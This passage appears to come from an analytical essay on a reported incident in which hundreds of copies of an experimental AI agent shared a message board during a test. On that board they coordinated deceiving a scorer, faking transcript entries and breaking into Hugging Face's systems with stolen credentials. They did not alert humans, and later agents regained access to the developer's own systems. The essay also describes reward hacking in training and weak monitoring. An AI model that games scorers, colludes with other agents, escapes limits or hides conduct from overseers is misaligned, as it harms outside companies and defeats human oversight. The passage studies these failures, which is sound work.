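Some agents accepted failure for the group's benefit. Learning about the scorer required experiments that could crash an agent or ruin its score, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers among agents whose budgets were nearly used up. One agent agreed, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the volunteer apparently went ahead.

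These volunteers often had little to lose. An agent that had seen the hidden text through the trick believed that the scorer would disqualify it anyway. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the likely benefit.

Early on 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. The researchers did not check the results closely.

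| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| Following an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

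Obedience therefore explains only part of the attack. Most of these agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, although they had learned from the group's projects to see the scorer as the obstacle. At least one also cited what the others were doing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At Abu Ghraib, Javal Davis was similarly reassured by the other guards' silence.

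### Refusals and silence

In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. These statements contradict what Fortune (2026) suggested in July, that the agents might not have considered their behaviour cheating.

Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. The attack continued without it. Another agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using login details it had no right to use.

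In one case an objection worked. An agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan. Judging by its name, the objector was the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face. If so, it still had some restraint, since it objected to deceiving a user even though it had been willing to attack the company's computers.

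No agent alerted a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no one to tell. None of them looked for a way to report, although the proposed email shows that at least one agent had found a possible way to contact people. Some took their concerns to the board instead, much as the Army had advised Adam Winfield to go to his own chain of command.

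Joseph Darby, the soldier who exposed the abuse at Abu Ghraib, and Justin Stoner, who exposed the Kandahar killings, could report to investigators. OpenAI's agents had no such channel in their tests. They also risked less by reporting, at most a test score, whereas Stoner's comrades had beaten him for an earlier complaint. The lack of a reporting channel may explain why no agent succeeded in raising the alarm, but not why so few considered it.

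A likely reason is that the agents were so alike. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one experimental model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The people in a platoon have different characters and histories, which makes it more likely that one of them will object. Seven hundred copies of a model are closer to one person facing the same decision 700 times. The single refusal shows that the copies did not all decide alike, but adding more of them would not have added an agent with different values.

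### What the transcripts can prove

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They could read only selected parts and relied on AI agents for most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind the other 5% of the attackers. The investigators found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. When one attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, an analysis agent played down the deception, partly because the board had approved the plan. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

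About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had faked, although the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents did this to deceive the scorer and seldom wrote about deceiving people. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases many of their thoughts.

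Agents described their experiments as "altruistic" or as a "sacrifice", but even exact quotations are hard to interpret. The words may only echo stories about teams and loyalty in the human writing that models learn from, and an agent's written reasoning may not be what caused its action. The agents' actions are stronger evidence. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ended their runs early in experiments that could benefit only others.

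### May to July

If the agents' standards slipped during those days in July, their conduct should have worsened, and newcomers should have been more reluctant than agents that had been on the board longer. Their conduct did worsen, with the board's main subject moving from valid solutions on 8 July to deceiving the scorer by 10 July and attacking another company on 11 July. But this may reflect opportunity more than weakening restraint, because hundreds of agents joined the attack soon after one found a way in. Newcomers were not noticeably reluctant. Those that reached the board during the attack quickly joined in, and many agents had been trying to cheat before they found the board.

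OpenAI's account of earlier episodes suggests that the agents acquired much of this disposition in training. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files it could not reach for its task, and tried to break through the limits on its internet access. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking whether any other agent had it. Others found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. By 26 May agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

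Agents in an ExploitGym test were using a message board again by late June. On 6 July OpenAI erased the messages by replacing the system that held them. It restarted testing the next day, and within about a day the new agents had created two boards, the second by an agent that did not know about the first. They had no old messages to copy, so the idea probably came from the model's weights. Their situation may also have contributed, since they faced the same impossible tasks and again shared a system they could write to.

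OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that training had rewarded the behaviour. One agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools did not allow, so it took control of the computer to change the time and earned the reward. Another had to recreate a hidden program but copied it instead, and also earned the reward. Such reward hacking became more common during the training that produced the main model, as did probing systems outside the task. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

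OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool. The company believes that the models began to also work together through channels they improvised, and that training then rewarded them for doing so.

This was norm drift that seems to have happened mostly during training. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to let agents break into other systems, but successive rewards made the model more likely to do so. The model's weights did not change during the July test. The case therefore resembles that of the Australian SAS, if Brereton was right that the attitudes behind the killings had formed in the soldiers' home units.

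The board still made a difference because it spread each discovery to hundreds of agents and allowed an agent to give up its own score to inform the rest. Measuring its effect would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without a board, which Wijk and colleagues could not do because OpenAI had shut the model down. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's review of its own records, which their investigation did not cover. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

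The agents' instructions also affected their behavior. After the attack, OpenAI ran the same test with the software and standing instructions from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Training had made break-ins likely in a loosely supervised test, but not inevitable.

### OpenAI's warnings and the end of the attack

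OpenAI's monitoring was the agents' remaining contact with people who held the original norm. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June staff following up a security alert saw that agents in a running test had improvised a board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity made the shared system unavailable. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, and they fixed the weakness the agents had used, but the incident-response leaders did not realise how significant the messages were. As with the Red Cross's warnings about Abu Ghraib, the organisation had the information and did not stop the conduct.

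The agents also did not correct themselves. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but do not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

This ended the attack on Hugging Face, but the conduct continued. Another group of agents later found the board and adopted some of its conventions. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained control of part of OpenAI's own systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests, and by 25 July it had ended all use and training of the main model.

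OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the staff who answered the alert on 27 June also knew about the message board and let the test continue.
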